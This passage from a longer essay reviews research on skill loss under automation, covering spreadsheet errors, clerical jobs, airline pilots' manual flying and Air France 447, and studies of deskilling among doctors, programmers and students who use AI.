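Powell and colleagues found almost no research on how often errors have such consequences. Mistakes changed the results by 1.2 per cent in one detailed audit, and changed one spreadsheet's results by 16 per cent in another. The audit of the three workbooks found 1,832 wrong cells, but no result wrong enough that it might have seriously harmed the company.

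Professional auditors told Panko in 2003 that about 5 per cent of spreadsheets had serious errors, but the accounting firm KPMG had found "major" errors in 91 per cent of the 22 spreadsheets it examined in the 1990s. The auditors and KPMG must have been describing very different spreadsheets or using very different definitions of a serious error. On this evidence, most large spreadsheets contain a mistake, but the share that mislead anyone about something important could be small or large.

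A few failures are well documented. On 4 October 2020 Public Health England announced that it had left 15,841 COVID-19 cases out of its daily figures over eight days. The BBC traced the problem to an old Excel file format that can hold only 65,536 rows. Each case took several rows, so a file filled up after about 1,400 cases and the rest were lost. The patients had received their results, but contact tracers were late to follow up people who might have been infecting others.

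JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. The bank's task force reported in January 2013 that staff had run a new model of the trading risk in a series of spreadsheets, copying and pasting data by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but divided it by their sum. If a rate rose from 4 to 6, for example, the formula gave 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2 instead of 2 ÷ 5 = 0.4. This probably made the market look half as volatile as it was. The error made the trades look safer to the people who were supposed to limit them, though it wasn't the reason the trades were chosen.

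Excel can turn the gene names SEPT2 and MARCH1 into the dates 2 September and 1 March. In 2016 Mark Ziemann, Yotam Eren and Assam El-Osta checked genetics papers that came with gene lists in Excel and found such errors in about a fifth of them. A few altered names in a long list rarely change a paper's conclusions, but they can mislead someone who reuses the list. In 2020 the committee that names human genes announced that it had renamed the affected ones, so that SEPT2 became SEPTIN2.

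### Panko's case for testing

Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, argues that "spreadsheet programs are not error-prone. People are error prone." In 14 laboratory studies, 967 people working alone got an average of 3.9 per cent of cells wrong. Professional programmers do only a little better at first. Four large collections of industrial inspections found faults in 1.9 to 3.7 per cent of lines of code.

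Software firms spend about a third of their development effort on testing, which reduces faults to between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of lines. Spreadsheet builders rarely test anything formally, perhaps because they don't think they need to. In one experiment, the typical student estimated a 10 per cent chance of having made an error, but 86 per cent of the students had made one. After hearing this in class, well over half of them still raised their hands to say they were among the 14 per cent who had made no errors. According to *Two Experiments in Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, telling people beforehand how often others had failed reduced their overconfidence.

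Many people check a spreadsheet by glancing at the results to see if they look reasonable. Panko compares this to treating a cold with whiskey. It is worth doing because it takes little effort, but it misses too many errors to be the only check. ICAEW, a British accountants' body, warns in *How to review a spreadsheet* that after a colleague takes a quick look at a spreadsheet, people may soon start saying it has "been audited".

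Reading every formula works better. In nine experiments, people who did this found an average of 60 per cent of the errors. If a reviewer removes 60 per cent of the errors from the spreadsheet with 150 formulas, the chance that any remain falls from 78 to 45 per cent. A second reviewer would lower it to 21 per cent and a third to 9 per cent, provided that each reviewer is as likely to catch one error as another.

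Reviewers tend to miss the same difficult errors. In one study, experienced developers looked for 14 errors, and each of the seven hardest was caught by fewer than 40 per cent of the developers. Building the spreadsheet in a group may help more. In one of Panko's experiments, 86 per cent of students working alone produced a spreadsheet with an error, compared with 27 per cent of groups of three, though there were only 15 groups.

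Knowledge of the subject also matters. Dennis Galletta, who later ran the spell-checker experiment, found that accounting experts caught more errors in a spreadsheet, while spreadsheet experts only worked faster. A skilled Excel user who doesn't understand depreciation can confirm that a formula refers to the right cells and still miss that it calculates the wrong thing.

Like spell-checkers, auditing software has missed errors and flagged correct work. One program that Powell and colleagues used missed 64 per cent of the wrong cells, and 90 per cent of its warnings were false alarms. AI can now do some of this checking. In *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025), the best model found all 12 errors planted in a simple spreadsheet, while the weakest found four.

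Panko is probably right that spreadsheets don't make people more careless. But testing was part of a professional programmer's job, and spreadsheets let people build models without learning to test them. By his argument, the quality of the work could therefore suffer even if office workers made only slightly more mistakes per formula than programmers did.

### The missing figures for paper

There seems to be no good error rate for the paper methods that spreadsheets replaced, so we can't tell whether spreadsheets made business calculations less accurate. One laboratory study found errors in 55 per cent of spreadsheets that students had drafted on paper and 48 per cent of those built on a computer. But both groups were writing spreadsheet formulas, so we can learn little from the study about clerks with ledgers, and only ten students used the computer.

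Arithmetic slips were more likely on paper than in a spreadsheet, because a clerk had to do every sum separately, while a spreadsheet user writes a formula once and copies it. Even a clerk who got only one calculation in a thousand wrong, on average, would have about a 73 per cent chance of making at least one slip in the 1,294 calculations of a typical spreadsheet.

Double-entry bookkeepers record every transaction in two accounts, and the totals have to match, so a mistake in one entry usually shows up. Traditional data-processing departments caught typing errors by entering the same data twice and comparing the two versions. Most spreadsheets have no such check unless the builder adds one. A bad formula can also repeat the same mistake in every row, whereas a clerk's slip started in a single entry.

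Many spreadsheets also replaced guesswork rather than earlier calculations. A small firm that might once have guessed at a price can now test ten in a spreadsheet before choosing one. Even a flawed model could improve on a guess, though it could also make a bad guess look like a careful calculation.

### Bookkeepers, accountants and clerks

Faster calculation removed some clerical work and increased demand for people who could interpret the results. NPR's Planet Money reported in 2015 that the United States had lost about 400,000 bookkeeping and accounting clerk jobs since 1980 and gained about 600,000 accountant jobs. Once an accountant or financial analyst could recalculate a forecast in seconds, clients could ask for several versions of it. Spreadsheets caused only part of this change. Firms also bought payroll and bookkeeping software, and a growing economy needs more accountants.

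Computers affected accounting clerks and inventory clerks very differently. Accounting clerks record transactions, reconcile statements and look for discrepancies, and computers took over much of the routine recording and adding. Inventory clerks count stock and work out prices. Computers took over the pricing, which had required more knowledge, and left the clerks to count stock.

Autor and Thompson found that accounting clerks' wages rose by 39 per cent while their employment fell by 32 per cent. Inventory clerks' wages fell by 13 per cent while their employment rose by 175 per cent. In a later version of *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2026) point out that earlier theories would have predicted similar results for the two jobs because both were highly exposed to automation. In their own theory, the outcome depends on whether the computer removes the expert or the routine part of a job.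 They define expert tasks as "problem-solving and decision-making tasks requiring specialized knowledge and ..." (quoted in EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*).

More recent data are consistent with the theory. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of job postings in 39 countries. They found that after the launch of ChatGPT, wages rose slightly in jobs where AI could do the less skilled tasks.

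Although accounting clerks' average wage rose, multiplying the changes in wages and employment suggests that their total pay fell by about 5 per cent (1.39 × 0.68 ≈ 0.95), while that of inventory clerks more than doubled. The average wage can also rise without anyone getting a raise, if the lower-paid clerks lose their jobs.

Clerks' work may also have become harder to learn. Beginners used to learn how a firm's accounts fitted together partly by copying entries and adding up columns. They now have less of that work to learn from and must judge discrepancies much sooner.

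## Autopilots: skills that fade when they are rarely used

When an airliner's automatic systems fail, the pilots have to take over at once, sometimes using skills they have hardly practised since training. They have much less time than an office worker, who can usually take an hour to track down a mistake in a spreadsheet.

The autopilot moves the aircraft's controls, and the autothrottle sets the engine power. A flight management computer follows a route the pilots entered in advance, working out where the aircraft is and when to turn. Another system monitors the equipment for faults and recommends what to do. Pilots flying by hand can still get help from a *flight director*, which uses bars on the display to show how to steer.

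### The part of the job that remains

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She wrote mainly about industrial plants but took some examples from aircraft.

Her argument starts with a designer who sees people as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, and must also watch the machine and take over if it fails.

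Taking over from an automatic system requires skill at the controls. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner. Something has usually gone wrong by the time a person has to take over, so the job is harder than normal operation.

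The operator also needs to understand the process and know its current state. Bainbridge pointed out that people forget knowledge they rarely use, and that they learn how a process behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing the results. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what it was doing. An operator responding to a sudden alarm doesn't have that time.

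Watching the machine is a poor substitute for running it. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people stop watching effectively for rare events after about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can detect the events instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working.

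The first people to supervise automated plants had once run them by hand and still had the skills. Their successors might never acquire those skills (never-skilling). Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual.

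Bainbridge collected little data of her own, but a review written about thirty years later, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that the problems persisted even though technology had become faster and more reliable. Her reasoning applies to anyone who supervises a machine that rarely fails, including a doctor using AI. Airline pilots are a good group to test it on, because researchers can safely switch off the automation in a flight simulator and record what the pilots do.

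### Flying by hand

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots in a simulator after they had passed a regular licence check. Each had to approach a runway in cloud with one engine shut down and no autopilot, autothrottle or flight director. They followed the instrument landing system, whose radio beams show whether an aircraft is left or right of the runway's centreline and above or below the correct descent path. The cloud was too low for a landing, so they also had to break off the approach and climb away.

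Examiners rated 22 per cent of the pilots as tolerable but notably weak. Total flying hours had no significant relationship with any measure of performance, but pilots who had flown more approaches by hand in the past month held their speed significantly more steadily during the approach, even though the number flown ranged only from zero to ten. The correlation was −0.44, so recent practice accounted for about 19 per cent of the variation in how steadily pilots held their speed (0.436² ≈ 0.19).

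Ebbatson used roughly 74 measures of how the pilots moved the controls and followed their route. Twelve were significantly related to recent practice, compared with about four expected by chance. A more serious problem is that pilots partly choose how often to fly by hand, and those who were already good at it may have been more willing to practise. Some described the choice as a "catch 22", because switching off the automation risked a mistake but leaving it on let their skills fade.

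Long-haul pilots have less choice because their schedules include few landings. *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, by Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers (co-pilots). The captains had averaged 3.4 landings in the previous 30 days, and the first officers 16.6. The airline picked all but two of the pilots at random and put the experiment on their work schedules, which kept confident pilots from volunteering in larger numbers than others. The researchers disabled the autopilot and flight director, so each pilot had to land by hand.

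Seven captains (26 per cent) and two first officers (7 per cent) strayed beyond the limits in the licensing standards. With so few failures, the captains would do at least this much worse by chance alone about 5 per cent of the time. The captains' typical deviation was more than twice the first officers', both sideways and vertically, which is stronger evidence that they flew less accurately. But the captains were also about twenty years older and flew a much heavier aircraft, and their latest simulator sessions had focused less on manual flying.

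Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, addressed part of this problem by testing 126 randomly selected pilots, including captains and first officers from both fleets. The long-haul pilots flew less accurately, and fleet predicted accuracy better than rank did. Recent practice also mattered more than total experience or time since flight school. The two fleets still flew different aircraft, but the results make it hard to attribute the long-haul captains' performance to age alone. Even pilots with thousands of hours seem to lose some precision when they rarely fly by hand.

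Pilots don't always notice their skills fading. In Ebbatson's study, 77 per cent thought that flying automated aircraft had made their manual flying worse. But Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes another study, in which 30 airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled. When they flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments, their performance on all five fell below the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate.

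### Keeping track of the flight

A pilot without automation also has to know where the aircraft is and what should happen next. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested this knowledge separately from skill at the controls. They put 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator with a co-pilot who carried out instructions but gave no advice.

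The pilots could still control the aircraft reasonably well. Flying to the airport on only the basic instruments, they left their assigned course on 1 of 48 occasions. They missed an assigned altitude on 5 and an assigned speed on 7, which was not significantly worse than with the autopilot on. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off.

The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, something none of them ever practised. Fifteen reached the first radio beacon, so they still knew how to use the older equipment. But four failed to descend to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Three later went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

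The researchers also gave the pilots faulty instruments after secretly switching off the warnings. When the altimeter lagged behind the aircraft's real altitude, all 16 remarked that something was wrong, but 12 followed it away from their assigned altitude. Five of those 12 never checked the other altimeters.

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when they used the flight management computer and 5 per cent when they navigated without it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. This fits Bainbridge's account. Pilots could stay in practice by checking the computer's work as it goes, but many seem to stop paying attention.

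Sixteen volunteers are a small sample. Casner and colleagues had no earlier scores for them, so they couldn't measure how much skill each pilot had lost. An ordinary co-pilot would have caught some of the mistakes. The contrast between the two kinds of skill is more convincing because the same pilots flew well and navigated badly.

Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, such as 300 feet of altitude, while the studies that found long-haul pilots' hand-flying had deteriorated also measured small ones. Both findings can be true, because a pilot's flying can become less precise without often becoming unsafe.

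### How fast skills fade

Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that showed the same contrast in people who had stopped flying altogether. Researchers trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots could still handle the controls well, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were.

Research on other skills has given similar results. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 53 articles on skills that people had stopped using. After more than a year without use, performance was about 1.4 standard deviations lower, and it had declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

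*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) pooled a much larger set of 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by about 0.08 standard deviations for each month without use, and speed by 0.06. After six months, the average person's accuracy would be down 0.48 standard deviations, to about the 32nd percentile of a newly trained group. People lost half their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half their gains in speed after about 13 months. At 0.08 standard deviations a month, accuracy would take about a year and a half to fall by 1.4 standard deviations, so the two meta-analyses are compatible.

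Airline pilots' hand-flying probably fades less than these figures suggest, because pilots still land by hand several times a month and have practised for years. But none of the 747 pilots had recently practised navigating without the computer, so that skill was much closer to the abandoned skills in the meta-analyses.

### Why flying still became safer

*Automation in the air dulls pilot skill* (Lowy, 2011) reported that safety officials and the industry worried that pilots' loss of hands-on skill would cause more fatal accidents. But flying kept getting safer. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres calculated that an airline passenger's risk of being killed on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–1977 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–2022.

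Both trends are possible because an automation failure leads to an accident only if the pilot can't handle it. The rate of unhandled failures is therefore the automation's failure rate multiplied by the chance that the pilot can't handle a failure. The table shows invented examples.

| Situation | Automation failures per 10,000 flights | Chance that the pilot fails | Unhandled failures per 10,000 flights |
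|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old system, practised pilots | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Much better system, rusty pilots | 1 | 30% | 0.3 |
| Much better system, practised pilots | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Slightly better system, rusty pilots | 20 | 30% | 6 |

In the second row, the pilots are six times as likely to fail, yet unhandled failures have fallen by 94 per cent. A pilot who starts with a 5 per cent chance of failing can become at most twenty times as likely to fail, because the chance can't exceed 100 per cent. If the automation becomes more than twenty times as reliable, unhandled failures must fall however much skill the pilots lose.

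Lost skill still matters even with the much better system, because practised pilots would have prevented five in six of the remaining unhandled failures. If the automation improves only fivefold, as in the last row, the loss of skill makes flying slightly more dangerous than before.

The accident figures can't show which row is closest to real life, because over the same decades engines became more reliable and aircraft gained systems that warn of high ground and other traffic. The long fall in deaths shows that these changes together outweighed any loss of skill, but pilots' skills may still have faded.

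### Air France 447

The calculation is misleading if it uses the pilot's chance of failing on an ordinary day, because the event that disables the automation can also make the pilot's job unusually hard. This happened to Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, on 1 June 2009. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from its recorders, which lay on the seabed for almost two years.

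The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet with two co-pilots at the controls while the captain rested. According to the BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The pilot flying made large control movements and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. It would have stayed almost level if he had made only small movements to keep the wings level.

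The aircraft then stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by lowering the nose, but the pilot flying kept moving the controls to raise it while the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected and didn't identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing everyone on board.

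The aircraft's systems made the situation harder to understand. The stall warning stopped whenever the measured speed was too low for the system to accept its readings as valid, even though the aircraft was still stalled. Lowering the nose was the right response, but it made the readings valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying responded to the warning by pulling up, and it stopped. The flight director's bars also kept disappearing and reappearing, and sometimes indicated that he should raise the nose.

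The accident was at least partly a case of never-skilling, although people often cite it as an example of skills that faded. The two co-pilots had practised stalls in simulators only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. In the seven months before the accident, both had also practised dealing with unreliable airspeed readings, again in a scenario they knew in advance. They had no training in flying by hand at high altitude, where a small change in the angle of the wings can set off the stall warning.

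Other crews might have struggled too. The BEA compared seventeen similar events and found that crews rarely used the official procedure for unreliable airspeed. Many thought the stall warning didn't make sense. In the simulator study by Casner and colleagues, a blocked airspeed system led 15 of the 16 pilots to fly slowly enough to trigger the stall warning, and half of them triggered it at least four times.

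Before the crash, Air France, Airbus and the regulators knew that ice could block the probes. They thought the procedure reduced the risk enough, because no aircraft had gone far off its flight path in any of the known cases. They had assumed that this fallback would work, but they didn't know how seldom crews used it.

### Keeping pilots in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators take manual control briefly during each shift, or giving them simulator practice if that was impractical. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions allowed. The studies of recent practice support this advice, although none assigned extra hand-flying at random. Haslbeck and Hoermann propose that long-haul pilots also fly some short-haul routes, which would give them more landings.

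Hand-flying may not maintain pilots' skills if the rest of the automation stays on. Casner and colleagues think following the flight director's bars probably doesn't keep pilots good at reading the basic instruments. Hand-flying also gives them no practice at navigation if the computer is still following the route. Airlines could train navigation separately and fairly cheaply, because there is good evidence that simulators on ordinary computers can maintain such skills.

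Full simulator sessions have not always made up for a lack of everyday practice. Haslbeck and colleagues tested pilots who all had four sessions a year, and the long-haul captains still flew less accurately. The content of the sessions probably matters as much as their frequency. In the 747 study, pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training handled the faulty instruments no better than the others, perhaps because they had practised only a few familiar faults.

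In 2018, Annemarie Landman and colleagues had 20 pilots practise dealing with control problems in a simulator, half in a predictable way and half with unpredictable and varied problems. Both groups did equally well on a familiar test, but the pilots who had trained unpredictably did better when the problem came as a surprise. Unpredictable practice addresses the weakness the BEA found in the Air France co-pilots' training, though the study was small and tested the pilots soon after they had practised.

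Since 2019, US airline pilots have had to practise full stalls and flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings in a simulator. If these skills fade at the average rate that Tatel and Ackerman found, pilots who never use them between sessions would lose half of their gain in accuracy in just over six months, so an annual session would be too infrequent. Airlines also replaced some airspeed probes with models less likely to ice up, which reduces failures but gives pilots even less experience of handling them.

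## AI and the skills of the people who use it

Pilots who rarely fly by hand lose some of their precision, and Bainbridge's argument implies that people who rely on AI will lose skill in the same way. Researchers have tested this directly by taking AI away from doctors, programmers, students and online volunteers and measuring what they could do. The studies of experienced doctors test whether people lose a skill they already had. Most of the others are about never-skilling, or failing to develop a skill in the first place, because the participants used AI while practising or learning.

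### Experienced doctors without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while slowly withdrawing it. The main aim is to find and remove *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems analyze the video and mark anything that looks like a polyp, the general name for such growths. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the *adenoma detection rate*, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one.

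Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. Doctors then worked with or without it depending on the date. The 19 doctors averaged nearly 28 years of experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

In roughly the three months before doctors began using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 colonoscopies (28.4 per cent). In the three months afterwards, they found them in 145 of the 648 colonoscopies they did without AI (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those patients. The rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

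The later group of patients was slightly younger than the earlier one, which should lower the detection rate, but it included more men, which should raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31 per cent lower than before. The unadjusted odds fell by about 27 per cent, so differences in age and sex don't explain the result.

Differences that nobody measured might still explain the study's result. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study didn't report withdrawal times, or how long the doctors spent looking. The doctors may have been more rushed after AI was introduced. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI to 1,382 afterwards, including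 those done with AI.

Critics also point out that none of the study's secondary measures fell significantly. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. I think the objection is weaker than it sounds.

The average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell 20 per cent, from 0.54 to 0.43, almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The average is just a noisier measure, because a few patients have many adenomas. Advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but only about 49 were found before and 41 after, too few to reveal a fall of a fifth.

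Budzyń and Romańczyk told The Hospitalist that detection rates fell more in centres where they had started higher. AI may have weakened good habits there, but chance could produce the same pattern, because a centre that has had three lucky months will usually do worse in the next three.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors probably hadn't forgotten how to find adenomas. They still did 648 colonoscopies without AI, compared with 795 before, so they had not gone out of practice as pilots do. A change of habit is more likely. Zhou describes an eye-tracking study in which people's eyes moved less over the video when AI was marking polyps. A doctor used to waiting for the marks may search less thoroughly without them. That habit would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

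### The Norwegian trial

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

The trial counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

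| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results changed significantly between the first phase and the last. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI, but after allowing for differences between the doctors, their results without it afterwards were almost the same as before. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a fall as large as the main Polish estimate, but not a smaller one.

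The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. And if the Polish doctors were mainly missing very small adenomas, a count limited to polyps of at least 5 mm would not show that loss.

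The trial is weaker evidence about learning. The less experienced doctors did their final colonoscopies an average of 17 months after their first ones. They might have improved more in that time if they had never used AI, but the trial had no such group for comparison. Three of these seven doctors also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

A Japanese study is a closer match to the Polish one. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years after it installed AI in half its examination rooms. They analysed 4,712 patients and found that detection without AI did not decline. Pedersen and colleagues warn that doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss. Even so, the Polish result looks more like a temporary change in behaviour, or an effect of the busier schedule,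 than a lasting loss of skill.

If doctors' unaided performance does fall while they are using AI, trials may exaggerate how much AI helps. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors using AI found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of patients, compared with 36.7 per cent without it. Part of that gap could come from doctors doing worse without AI than they used to. Checking this would require knowing which doctors in each trial had already used AI.

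There is less evidence about whether medical trainees who use AI fail to learn. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) mentions a junior doctor who struggled to explain the reasoning in a "flawless" note that AI had written. It also discusses *mis-skilling*, or learning something wrong in a way that looks like real learning. In one experiment it cites, medical students' diagnoses were less accurate with misleading AI explanations than with no explanation. This result shows how bad advice affects a diagnosis, but not what the students could do later without it.

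### Programmers learning a new library

Programmers often have to learn a new *library*, a collection of ready-made code for a particular purpose. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write correct code for both tasks if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

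The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15 per cent of the marks, although Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17 per cent. The effect size was 0.74, which would put the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the group without AI. AI users weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. But all the AI users finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time.

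The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to work out how to fix them, which is probably how they learned. This is a problem if programmers are expected to supervise AI, because finding errors is a large part of supervising it.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six groups.

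| How they used the AI | People | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with a few questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
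| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69 per cent, and the 12 in the bottom three about 33. These figures and the 4.15-point gap imply that the group without AI averaged about 66 per cent. People who used AI to understand the code therefore seem to have learned about as much as people without it.

However, the participants chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks why a piece of code works may already be more curious or a better programmer, and might have scored well in either group. The groups are also tiny. A fairer test would randomly assign some people to ask only about concepts and others to let the AI write everything.

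The quiz also came straight after the tasks. A programmer who handed the first hour's work to the AI might still learn Trio over the next month, when something breaks and the AI can't fix it, or might keep handing over the work and never learn it. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with coding agents, which need fewer instructions than a chat assistant, but they didn't test one.

Programmers' own accounts are consistent with the experiment. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) draws on the accounts of 13 junior developers, most of whom said they learned less deeply with AI than through reading and trial and error. In 12 of the accounts, AI had replaced senior colleagues for questions about things like syntax, while the seniors still answered questions about the project and its design. Such accounts can't replace a test, because people can misjudge their own skills, as pilots sometimes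 did when asked about their flying.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found that practice style differed between cohorts of learners in a way consistent with AI use. Its tests do not establish that AI caused the difference.

### Giving up sooner

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether using AI for a few minutes affects how people work immediately afterwards. The researchers ran three experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In each, some people worked through a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, while others worked without it. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. People could skip a problem without penalty, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

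| Final three problems | People analysed | Correct after AI | Correct without AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped without AI |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in the first experiment. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this test by copying the AI's answers. The rule removed 26 per cent of the group without AI and only 3 per cent of the group with it, so the AI group kept more of its members who were weak at fractions.

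In the second experiment, everyone first took a short test without AI, which the researchers used to decide whom to exclude. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, or about one extra wrong or skipped problem for every five or six people. The difference in skipping was no longer significant. The claim that AI makes people give up therefore depends more on the reading experiment, which was the smallest of the three.

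How people used the AI seemed to matter here too. In the second experiment, the 61 per cent of the AI group who said they had mainly asked for answers got 65 per cent of the final problems right. Those who had asked for hints or clarification got 76 per cent right, about the same as people without AI.

But the people who had access to AI and said they hadn't used it got 89 per cent, compared with 77 per cent for the group that never had access. Neither group used AI, so avoiding it can't explain the difference. Those who chose not to use it were probably more able or more determined, even though the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start. Similar differences may explain part of the gap between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers.

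People don't forget how to add fractions in fifteen minutes, so the difference between the groups probably has other causes. The people without AI had just practised on 11 problems, which probably helped them with the last three. Liu and colleagues also suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, so they had little reason to persist once they lost the AI. A student sitting an important exam might behave differently.

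Other experiments have examined what people retain from work they did with AI. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI let consultants without technical training do data science, but they could no longer do it once they lost access to the AI. Margondai and colleagues describe a study of 54 people writing essays, in which 83 per cent of those who used a language model couldn't accurately quote from the essay they had just finished. Other researchers have since criticised the study's analysis and reporting, and Margondai and colleagues treat it as suggestive at most.

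### Answers and hints in schools

In a 2025 study, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave some high-school students unrestricted access to GPT-4 during mathematics practice and gave others a version designed to tutor them with hints. The students with unrestricted access solved more practice problems than students without AI but did worse in a later exam taken without AI. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site, reports a 17 per cent difference in exam scores.

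The version that gave hints did much less harm. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, say it avoided the harm, while Liu and colleagues say it partly reduced it. Either way, the tool's design mattered. As with calculators, looking only at the results students achieved with the tool would have been misleading.

An AI tutor can also teach well. Greg Kestin and colleagues gave Harvard undergraduates two physics lessons in random order, one in a well-designed class and one with an AI tutor built for the course. Students learned roughly twice as much with the AI tutor, as measured by a test immediately after the lesson. In eleven Ghanaian schools, an AI mathematics tutor on WhatsApp raised scores by about 0.36 standard deviations. In five British secondary schools, an AI drafted messages to pupils and a human tutor checked them before they were sent. These pupils did at least as well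 as those whose tutors wrote every message themselves.

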